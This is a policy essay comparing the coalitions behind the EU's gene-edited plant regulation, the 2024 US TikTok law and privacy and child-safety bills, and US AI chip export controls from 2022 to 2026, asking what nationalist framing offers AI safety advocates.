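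Europe's rules barely changed. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that they also covered newer gene-editing methods, which make precise changes and need not add genes from another species. One explanation is that people who objected to corporate ownership of food had no reason to change their minds when safety studies were reassuring. Joining safety to another grievance can make a coalition more durable but less responsive to evidence about safety. A simpler explanation is that an EU law stays in force until a large majority of governments agrees to change it.

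According to the European Commission, the EU adopted a new regulation on gene-edited plants on June 17, 2026. It entered into force on July 16 and will apply from July 17, 2028. Until then, the old rules still cover these plants. Six countries voted against the regulation in April and three abstained (Council of the European Union, 2026).

The new law divides edited plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding are exempt from most of the GM rules, but their seed bags must carry a label. More heavily altered plants still need a risk assessment and authorization, as does any edited plant that tolerates herbicides or makes a known insecticide, the two traits on which Monsanto built its business. Those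 exclusions may reflect concerns about farming, such as herbicide use, as much as old hostility to the company.

The law also includes mild measures to address the worry about corporate control. Developers seeking the lighter treatment must declare relevant patents, and an expert group will study the effects of patents on breeders. A code of conduct on fair licensing is voluntary.

The coalition is still active. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced a legal challenge in September, saying there was no evidence that the edited plants were harmless, according to TASR's *PM Fico* (2026). More than 300 organizations and public figures had urged the government to sue, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food. A German organic breeding association and others have filed a separate suit. ENSSER, a network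 of dissenting scientists, also calls for the law's withdrawal in its statement *Slovak Academy of Science ignores science to support NGT Regulation*.

### Did strict rules protect the largest companies?

Critics of the European approach say that costly approvals helped the firms the campaigners opposed, because only large companies could afford them. Opponents of California's and New York's frontier AI laws make a similar objection on behalf of start-ups, or "little tech."

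EU approval of a genetically modified crop can take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), from a site for legal scholars, calls the old rules "investment-choking." A 2011 survey of large developers, commissioned by an industry group, put the average cost of bringing one engineered trait to market worldwide at $136 million. Tests and paperwork for regulators accounted for about $35 million of that, which is only a quarter of the total but still more than most universities or small breeders could raise.

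Public projects have suffered. In 2021 the Philippines approved the cultivation of Golden Rice, which public researchers engineered to supply vitamin A, but a court revoked the approval in 2024 after campaigners sued. However, university scientists in Hawaii and New York won American approval for a virus-resistant papaya in the 1990s, so the approval process did not always shut out public developers.

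Evidence from India supports both sides. Herring (2007), in *Whose Numbers Count?*, reports that the first three approved varieties of Bt cotton came from Mahyco-Monsanto, Monsanto's Indian joint venture. Sellers of unapproved local varieties in Andhra Pradesh had to shut down. But by June 2006 the government had approved 58 varieties, and it approved 49 more on a single day in 2007. The approval requirement evidently did not keep other seed sellers out for long, but many of them licensed Monsanto's gene, so there was less competition than the number of varieties suggests. In Gujarat in 2005, Herring found illegal local packets selling for 300 to 500 rupees, while official ones cost 1,450 to 1,800.

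The timing suggests that regulation was not the main cause of concentration. Chemical and drug companies were already buying seed firms in the 1980s, before any GM crop was on sale, and Schurman and Munro (2006) cite a 1988 account of the buyouts. Patents made the purchases attractive, because a company that owned a valuable gene also wanted good varieties to put it in. The US seed market also became highly concentrated, despite lighter rules. Government economists estimate that Bayer and Corteva supplied roughly 70% of the country's corn seed and two-thirds of its soybean seed from 2018 to 2020.

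Bayer's purchase of Monsanto for about $63 billion fits the same pattern. It followed the merger of Dow and DuPont, which produced Corteva, and the sale of Syngenta to a Chinese state company. Crop prices were low at the time, and the companies wanted to sell seeds and pesticides together. Regulators made Bayer sell businesses worth about $9 billion to a rival, BASF. Approval costs may have given large companies a further advantage, but Monsanto made most of its money in the Americas, outside Europe's regulatory system.

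The protests made large companies nervous as well as small ones, which may have encouraged concentration in another way. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of drug companies in Germany, finds that the movement increased uncertainty about investment and turned some of them away from biotechnology projects there. Between 1999 and 2001, three of the world's largest life sciences companies put their farm divisions up for sale, and such sales left fewer firms in the business.

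Strict rules probably affected which crops reached farmers more than they affected which companies dominated the market. The 2026 law will provide a better test of this. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists patents among the concerns the law leaves open. If approval costs kept small breeders out, many of them should bring edited plants to market after July 2028. If the same few companies supply most of those plants, patents will be the more likely reason for their dominance.

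## The TikTok law and the privacy and child-safety bills of 2024

In 2024 the US Congress considered three major bills that addressed complaints from members of both parties that social media companies collected too much personal data and harmed children. The only one to become law was aimed at a single Chinese-owned app, TikTok. Europe's rules on GM crops, by contrast, applied to every seed company, wherever it was based.

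The House Energy and Commerce Committee handled all three bills under the same chair, the Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers. This makes them a better comparison than most in politics, but the bills differed in much more than how they were framed.

### What each bill required

| Bill | Who had to act | Main duty | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (the TikTok law) | ByteDance, TikTok's Beijing-based owner, and the app stores and web hosts that carried the app | Sell TikTok or lose the US market | Signed on April 24 |
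| American Privacy Rights Act | Most companies that held personal data | Collect only what a product or service needs | Committee canceled its vote on June 27 |
| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) | Platforms that minors used or were likely to use | Take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors | Senate passed it 91–3 on July 30; no House vote |

The TikTok bill moved fastest, becoming law in 50 days. ProPublica's *H.R.7521* (2024) records its introduction on March 5 and House passage on March 13. The vote was 352 to 65, with 197 Republicans and 155 Democrats in favor, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 86*. The bill stalled in the Senate until House leaders added a revised version to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The revision gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok instead of 180. The Senate passed the package on April 23 by 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it the next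 day.

TikTok, many of its users and civil liberties groups opposed the bill, mostly on free speech grounds. Donald Trump, then a candidate, opposed it because he thought it would help Facebook, which he called an enemy of the people. He used anger at Big Tech against a nationalist bill, but most House Republicans still voted for it.

The privacy bill had more varied opponents. It would have overridden most state privacy laws and let people sue companies that broke its rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted changes to both provisions. Democrats and civil rights groups had supported a section against discrimination in the use of personal data, but some Republicans disliked it. According to *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (Kerry, 2026), Rodgers dropped the section to satisfy those Republicans and lost the support of Democrats and civil rights groups.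 House Republican leaders also opposed the bill. The committee canceled its vote two minutes before it was due to start, according to Axios (2024).

KOSA would have created a "duty of care," a legal obligation for platforms to take reasonable measures against harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The Senate passed it with a companion bill that would have banned advertising targeted at minors. The three senators who voted no, Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Ron Wyden, feared censorship and vague, sweeping duties, according to Millar and Marshall. Snap, which owns Snapchat, supported KOSA, while NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, opposed it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved an amended version in September, but Speaker Mike Johnson, who also worried about free speech, never brought it to the floor.

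### The same complaints about one owner

Supporters of the TikTok bill also used the arguments for the privacy and child-safety bills. Michael McCaul called the app a threat to national security "and young Americans' mental health" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Issues Statement on Bill Addressing Critical TikTok Threat*. The Daily Signal reports that Johnson said apps like TikTok let the Chinese Communist Party push harmful content to young people and harvest Americans' locations and purchasing habits. Rodgers also presented the bill as protection for Americans' data.

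The clearest case is the floor speech by Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. In *Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (Pallone, 2024), he criticized Big Tech's "invasive surveillance practices" before turning to foreign adversaries. American companies also collected locations and purchasing habits, and the bill did nothing to stop them. Under the bill, an American buyer of TikTok could have kept gathering the same data and showing teenagers the same videos.

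There was a reasonable argument for treating ByteDance differently. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence services, and in December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to try to find journalists' sources. The Chinese government can't give the same orders to an American company. The argument is stronger for data than for children's mental health, because a video about extreme dieting does the same damage whoever owns the app, unless the owner is promoting such videos on purpose.

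Congress did pass one privacy rule that year, but like the TikTok law, it was aimed only at foreign adversaries. It barred data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea or to companies those countries control. American brokers could still sell the same data to buyers in the United States. Pallone and Rodgers sponsored the bill, which the House passed 414 to 0 in March and which became law in the same package as the TikTok bill. Two months later, the general privacy bill failed in the committee that Pallone and Rodgers led.

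### Whether the frame made the difference

In the same few months, bills that came from the same committee and addressed similar worries led to two laws against foreign adversaries and none that covered everyone. That looks like strong evidence that the nationalist frame produced the TikTok law, but the foreign bills were also much narrower, and narrow bills draw less opposition.

ByteDance lobbied hard, and in March TikTok urged its users to call Congress. McCaul took the calls as proof that the Chinese Communist Party could mobilize Americans. Few American companies had reason to help ByteDance, and some stood to gain from TikTok's removal. In 2022, Meta had paid Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to campaign against TikTok. In Yandle's terms, the TikTok bill had bootleggers who wanted it to pass, while companies that would have had to change their business opposed the privacy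 bill.

Privacy bills also raise the question of whether federal law should override state law, which the TikTok bill avoided because no state law forced the sale of an app. The 2022 predecessor of the American Privacy Rights Act passed its House committee 53 to 2 without help from fear of China. It died because Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker, would not bring it to the floor over the objections of California's leaders, who wanted to keep their state's stronger rules.

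Two other bills suggest that a bill's breadth affected its chances, apart from any nationalist argument. The RESTRICT Act of 2023, which the Biden White House endorsed, relied on the same nationalist argument as the TikTok law but would have given the Commerce Department broad powers over technology from six foreign adversaries. Critics attacked it as government overreach, and it stalled. The narrower Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent within 48 hours of a request. The House passed it 409 to 2, though it applies mainly to American companies and was not motivated by fear of China.

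Lawmakers also agreed on child safety without China as a shared opponent. KOSA won 91 votes in the Senate after a campaign against the largest American companies. Senator Richard Blumenthal, its Democratic sponsor, reminded colleagues in the Congressional Record's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024) that they had summoned "Mark Zuckerberg and every other Big Tech CEO." In *Statement on Senate Passage of the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act* (2024), Biden said he wanted to "hold Big Tech accountable for the national experiment" on children. Anger at Big Tech evidently brought both parties together, but it did not get the bill past the House leadership.

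Classified briefings may also have won votes for the TikTok bill. The Energy and Commerce Committee held a closed hearing on March 7, just before it approved the bill 50 to 0, and some members said the intelligence had persuaded them. Others were unimpressed, including Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, who said after a briefing on the eve of the House vote that nothing she had heard was unique to TikTok. Outsiders can't judge the intelligence, and the briefings' effect is hard to separate from that of the nationalist framing, because officials were making the same argument with more authority.

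The aid package mattered more to the TikTok bill's passage in the Senate than in the House, which had already passed the bill by itself. In the Senate, the bill had gone to the Commerce Committee on March 14 and stayed there. Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, supported the later version that gave ByteDance more time, but senators who wanted to send weapons to Ukraine could not easily have voted against the package over an app. Without the package, the bill might have waited as long as KOSA, on which its sponsors had spent three years.

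The nationalist frame therefore probably explains why Congress chose this target and why 155 Democrats joined a Republican's bill. It doesn't by itself explain the bill's speed, which owed a lot to the small number of companies affected and to the aid package. The TikTok law also doesn't show that the same frame would get a rule for American companies passed. Chip controls also restrict what China can get, so in this respect they are much more like the TikTok law than like a testing requirement for American AI developers.

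### From a ban to a joint venture

ByteDance sued instead of selling. On January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland*. The justices relied on the government's interest in keeping the data of 170 million American users away from China. They did not rely on its separate fear that China would manipulate what users saw, or on the classified evidence it submitted. TikTok objected that the law did not cover other apps that could collect as much data. The Court answered that Congress did not have to deal with a whole problem at once.

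TikTok shut down in the United States on the night of January 18, 2025, and came back the next day, after Trump promised to delay enforcement. On January 20, his first day in office, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed a single extension of 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. Trump signed four more orders. The last, in September, gave the parties until January 2026 to complete a deal. Congress did little to stop him, although many of its members had called the app an urgent threat.

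The deal closed on January 22, 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, each took 15% of a new joint venture that runs the American app. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats an app as under foreign control. Oracle stores American users' data. ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American data. ByteDance's companies kept the advertising and shopping businesses.

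The TikTok venture probably does not meet the terms Congress set, since the law said a sale must end any cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. But the law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had already approved the arrangement. The transfer probably makes it harder for Beijing to obtain Americans' data, but it did not reduce how much the app collects. The venture's new privacy policy allows it to collect users' precise locations if their settings permit, which TikTok had previously said it did not do in the United States.

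The law delivered less than its supporters had asked for. A nationalist coalition wrote a strict rule about ownership, and a president who had changed his mind about the app decided what the rule meant. AI safety advocates who rely on such a coalition would face the same risk with any rule that depends on the president's willingness to enforce it.

### Privacy and child safety in 2026

House Republicans have since used the nationalist argument to support a privacy bill. Brett Guthrie, who succeeded Rodgers as chair, defended the SECURE Data Act at a June 2026 hearing by saying "We're competing with China to innovate," according to a transcript by Tech Policy Press. Like the 2024 bill, the act would override state privacy laws, but it would offer weaker protections in return. Individuals could not sue under it, and companies could collect any data relevant to purposes they had disclosed, so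 a broadly worded privacy policy would let them collect almost anything.

In *Pallone on Republicans' SECURE Data Act* (2026), published by House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, Pallone said the new bill drew on state laws that Big Tech had pushed. Two years earlier, he had opposed surveillance by Big Tech and by China in the same speech. The China argument had helped Republicans and Democrats agree on TikTok, but with the new bill it served as a reason for lighter rules, and the parties split over it.

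By September 2026, privacy experts saw almost no chance of a federal law that year. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP said Congress had few working days left and other priorities, including catastrophic AI risk (Quinlan 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). States have filled some of the gap. Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama recently passed general privacy laws that take effect in 2027, and each new state law gives more members of Congress a law to defend against federal preemption.

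The child-safety bills have gone further. On June 29, 2026, the House passed its own version, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117 (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). The bill calls for "reasonable policies" on platforms against certain harms, including sexual exploitation and drug sales, and requires parental controls that also cover AI chatbots. It does not include KOSA's duty of care. Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's Republican sponsor, opposed the House bill, as did Blumenthal and Cantwell. A Senate committee approved KOSA unanimously in August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). In October the two chambers still had not agreed, and one House Republican hoped to add a minimum age for social media to any compromise (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026).

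Some senators are trying to pass an online safety bill by attaching it to a larger one, the method that got the TikTok law through the Senate. The bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin, would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. It is part of a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Mollenkamp (2026), *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. The Hawley-Durbin bill is far narrower than KOSA, but unlike the TikTok law it would apply to American companies. In mid-November Durbin, who retires in January, was urging Congress to pass the defense bill before the session ended.

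## US chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

Limits on selling AI chips to China are the oldest major American AI policy to rest on rivalry with China, and few AI policies have more support in both parties. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Sutter 2025), a report for Congress, traces the tightening of controls on advanced chips back to 2018. The Biden administration announced the first sweeping rules on October 7, 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out. It justified them by saying that China might use advanced computing for purposes such as designing weapons of mass destruction and monitoring its own citizens. Safety advocates therefore joined a project that national security officials had already started, rather than recruiting nationalists to their own. People who fear catastrophe disagree about whether that project helps them.

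### Why a government can control chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are much easier to police than algorithms, which can be emailed across a border. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them, and officials can count them and measure their speed.

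Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of those in Taiwan. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Because companies throughout this supply chain use American tools and software, the US claims authority over foreign-made chips as well. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology can need a US license before it goes to China.

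The rules rely on a score called total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Chips from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, score more than twice as high.

### Four years of rules and workarounds

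Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a license for China if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on an existing chip without lowering its score and sold it to China as the A800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed test. It added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so that buyers could not get around the limit with many small chips.

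Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but reads its memory very fast, making it useful for running trained models. The Biden administration accepted this. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" of this less powerful kind, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended controls to most of the world. The rule placed few limits on about 18 close allies, capped how many chips most other countries could buy, and kept China and other adversaries shut out. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run it. Large foreign buyers would have had to meet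 security standards. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying it would have stifled innovation and offended friendly countries.

The Trump administration repeatedly changed its policy on chip sales to China. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for such sales and began reviewing applications case by case, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

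Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25% tariff on advanced chips that enter the US on their way to customers elsewhere. The tariff is not a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. The chips pass through the US because the license conditions require an independent laboratory there to check each product's performance and security, but nobody has to test the AI models that buyers train on the chips.

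Few Chinese companies bought the H200. Nvidia had sold none in China by February 24, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Licenses granted in May attracted little interest, and H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

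### A bill that failed in 2025

Congress tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Amazon supported it, since they buy enormous numbers of Nvidia chips and would have gotten priority. In Yandle's terms they were bootleggers, although their interests happened to match the hawks' closely.

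The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its version of the annual defense bill (NDAA). Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House backing, and House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final text. The House passed the final bill 312–112 and the Senate 77–20, and Trump signed it on December 18, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Attaching a measure to a bill that always passes doesn't guarantee that it becomes law, because a few negotiators can remove it in private.

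### Three bills for the 2026 defense bill

In 2026 Banks proposed a different bill and had more allies. Congressional leaders have agreed to put it and two other chip measures in this year's NDAA.

| Bill | Senate sponsors include | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Banks, Elizabeth Warren | Ban sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and other adversaries for 18 months, and make the Commerce Department justify sales of weaker ones to Congress |
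| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad, and reports from exporters when chips go astray |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts, Chuck Schumer | Press allies to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines, and apply American controls to their companies if they refuse |

The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. Senate in April, reflects what officials had learned from Nvidia's workarounds. Its tightest restrictions apply to any chip that scores 21,000 or more or has a performance density of at least 21. The H200, with a density of about 19, falls just under both limits, while Blackwell chips exceed the first. Chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 face much lower thresholds, so Nvidia could not simply design a new chip that falls below the main limits. The bill's limit on memory speed is also low enough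 to cover the H20.

For chips below the top level, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress each proposed license and wait at least 30 days. It would have to certify, among other things, that the buyer would not support China's military or surveillance and that the sale would not reduce America's lead in installed computing power. Commerce officials would write these certifications, so Congress would still depend partly on the president, as it did when Trump declined to enforce the TikTok law.

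The bill also requires a government-wide plan to "win the artificial intelligence race," called the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy. As introduced, the bill would have canceled existing licenses and blocked new ones until two weeks after Congress received the plan.

The ban became weaker on its way into the defense bill (NDAA). When Banks and Warren announced the AI OVERWATCH Act in May, they said it would keep the most capable chips from adversaries "under any circumstances" (Senate Banking Committee, *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). In July, Banks's office announced that the Senate's version of the NDAA included the act, with a ban lasting 18 months (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead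 of facing an outright ban.

On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed from a lawmaker, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of December 4, leaders had agreed to include all three bills but had not released the final text, so none was yet law. Faisal reports that the agreed version of AI OVERWATCH also covers Chinese companies that remotely rent advanced chips in foreign data centers, which a ban on shipments wouldn't stop.

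### Who joined, and what they said

The bills' supporters include people who agree on little else. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish foreign policy institute, endorsed AI OVERWATCH on the day its sponsors introduced it. Several Democrats also endorsed it, although Democratic voters in the AI Policy Institute's polling were somewhat less supportive of export controls than Republicans. The AI Policy Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, both advocacy groups concerned with AI risk, have campaigned for stronger chip controls. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to halt data center construction also has an export clause.

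Five of the Senate sponsors explained their support in the May announcement, and all of them cited China, jobs or military advantage. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, came closest to the safety camp's concerns when she said that AI and chips in the wrong hands could do as much damage as conventional weapons, but she meant foreign hands. None of the five mentioned testing AI models or losing control of them.

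Banks presented the bill as a way to write Trump's own chip policy into law, while Schumer and Warren saw it as a way to restrain him. When Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, Schumer accused the president of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race." Roll Call reports that Democrats used the visit to press for votes while the defense bill was stuck until after the elections. The bills were still in the package in December.

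Warren combined nationalism with anger at Big Tech when she said during Xi's visit that "tech billionaires like Nvidia's Jensen Huang" should not be negotiating away export controls. Nationalists and critics of Big Tech usually see American companies in opposite ways, but Nvidia is an easy target for both because it is an American giant criticized for selling to China.

At a December 3 hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Warren said, "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence," according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). She immediately added that people could oppose arming the Chinese military whatever they thought of AI regulation in general. That argument helps recruit votes for the chip bills, but it also means that senators can vote for them without committing to any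 rules for American developers.

Anthropic supports the controls, while industry groups representing most of its competitors and suppliers lobby against them, according to Roll Call. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The company also has a commercial interest in the controls, because it buys chips rather than selling them and the controls hold back its Chinese rivals.

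### The nationalist case for selling chips

Opponents of the bills also talk about beating China. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended H20 sales on television by saying that the US wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack," meaning its chips and the software written for them. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and Huang argued that China would build its own alternative if it couldn't buy American chips. When the January 2026 rule came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

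The administration applied the same idea to other countries. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited American companies to put together export packages of chips, models and other AI technology. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the result as a dual-track policy that tightens access to the best chips while spreading American systems and standards abroad.

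Industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, told congressional leaders in September that location tracking would reinforce a perception that American products "cannot be trusted." On the right, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) warned that the chip measures would harm the American industry. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) replied with the opposite nationalist argument, that Washington could not claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes for China.

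Weak demand for the H200 counts against the argument that sales create dependence. Washington allowed China to buy a chip far better than the H20, but hardly anyone there bought it. The 25% charge and the license conditions may have discouraged some buyers. But Beijing was also urging companies to use Chinese chips, and allowing sales won't make a country dependent on American technology if it is trying to avoid that dependence.

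In *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, Mollenkamp found members of Congress using the race to justify coal power, faster permits and lighter regulation as well as chip limits. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that people just kept talking about the race. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told her that the competition is real but that people use the story of a race to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their merits.

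### Why the bills moved in 2026

GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH had the same lead sponsor, nationalist argument and legislative vehicle, so something else must have changed for one to fail and the other to get as far as it did.

*Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after admitting an affair with a business executive whom American authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence, and that Nvidia's board brought him back on November 23 after Trump vouched for him. The executive had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Federal investigators were already looking into whether buyers had sent chips on to China illegally. At the December Senate hearing, Huang denied giving her confidential information and said that Nvidia had followed the rules, but he acknowledged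 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

Scott first endorsed the bills on the day of that hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The timing suggests that the scandal helped, but the scandal can't explain the bills' earlier progress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March, and all three bills were on their way into the Senate's defense bill by mid-July. China's embassy was objecting to them that month, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

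The White House's reversal on H200 sales better explains that earlier progress. It gave Democrats a reason to attack Trump from the right on China, and it alarmed Republicans who thought he had gone too far. House members from the committees that oversee exports were already objecting in January, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The nationalist frame made it possible for the two parties to form a coalition against the decision.

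### Whether chip controls make AI safer

None of the three bills is itself a safety measure. The safety case for them is indirect, and it has two parts.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that denying chips to authoritarian governments gives democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully. If American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, they can delay a dangerous model by up to six months without falling behind. If chip limits extend the lead to a year, they can delay it by up to a year.

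The time gained through export controls improves safety only if developers use it to be more cautious, and the bills don't require this. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also race one another, and a ban on sales to China doesn't address that. Amodei expects laws and industry standards to handle competition at home. Those laws would have to be passed separately, and many of the senators who want to beat China think they would cause the US to lose.

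It is also uncertain how much the controls delay China's AI development. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more power for the same work. The comparison covers only two sites, and China may spread its chips more widely, but a gap of that size is hard to explain without a shortage of chips. The best Chinese models are nevertheless only some months behind the American ones, so a very large advantage in computing has so far produced a modest lead.

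The second safety argument for controls is that they would make an international agreement easier to enforce. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sketches how inspectors could check a limit on training large models. Chips would occasionally store a record of the model they were working on, data centers would keep enough information to show what training had produced that record, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could assemble a hidden supply. The Chip Security Act would begin this tracking for exported American chips. That is probably the most useful provision in the three bills for someone who fears losing control of AI, though its sponsors want it as a way to catch smugglers.

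Critics answer that controls make such an agreement less likely. In July the Chinese embassy called on the US to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, but this is weak evidence because the embassy would have objected to the bills whatever their purpose. A stronger point is that Congress may write the race into law. The Victory Strategy would have officials plan how to win, which would leave little room for the shared limits that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to keep possible.

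Controls may also speed up China's own chip industry, as Nvidia argues. In December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this doesn't show that China can do without Nvidia. Beijing was also spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before 2022. The controls probably made an existing policy more urgent, while the limits on chipmaking machines made it harder to carry out.

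For safety, the controls' effect on verifying an AI agreement may matter more than their effect on the race. American officials can require trackers on American chips, but no American law requires them on Huawei's. If China makes more of its computing power at home, exporters' records would cover less of it, and verification would then depend on inspections that Beijing would have to accept.

On balance, the controls have probably limited how many organizations can build the most powerful systems, which reduces one source of danger. So far they have done nothing about the danger from the organizations that can still build them. The repealed diffusion rule came closer because it was meant to protect the weights of American models, but no part of the nationalist coalition has fought to restore it.

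### The report on Chinese models

Chip controls cannot stop Americans from using models Chinese companies have already built. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, an article in The Record, describes a report published on November 20, 2026, by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The report's examples of American companies that have adopted Chinese models with downloadable weights include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies chose them because the models were cheap, easy to customize and good, which suggests the chip shortage has not kept Chinese developers out of the American market.

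The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them.

The first recommendation may have some value for safety, because a hospital or power company that relies on a foreign model has little recourse if the model behaves badly. The second is a problem for people who fear catastrophe, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or shut the model down, and users can strip out its safeguards. This is true of American and Chinese models alike. If American models merely replaced Chinese ones of equal ability, the danger might not grow much, and American regulators would at least have authority over the developer before release. But the chairs want American open models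 strong enough to win customers back, which means making more capable systems available to everyone.

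## California's and New York's frontier AI laws

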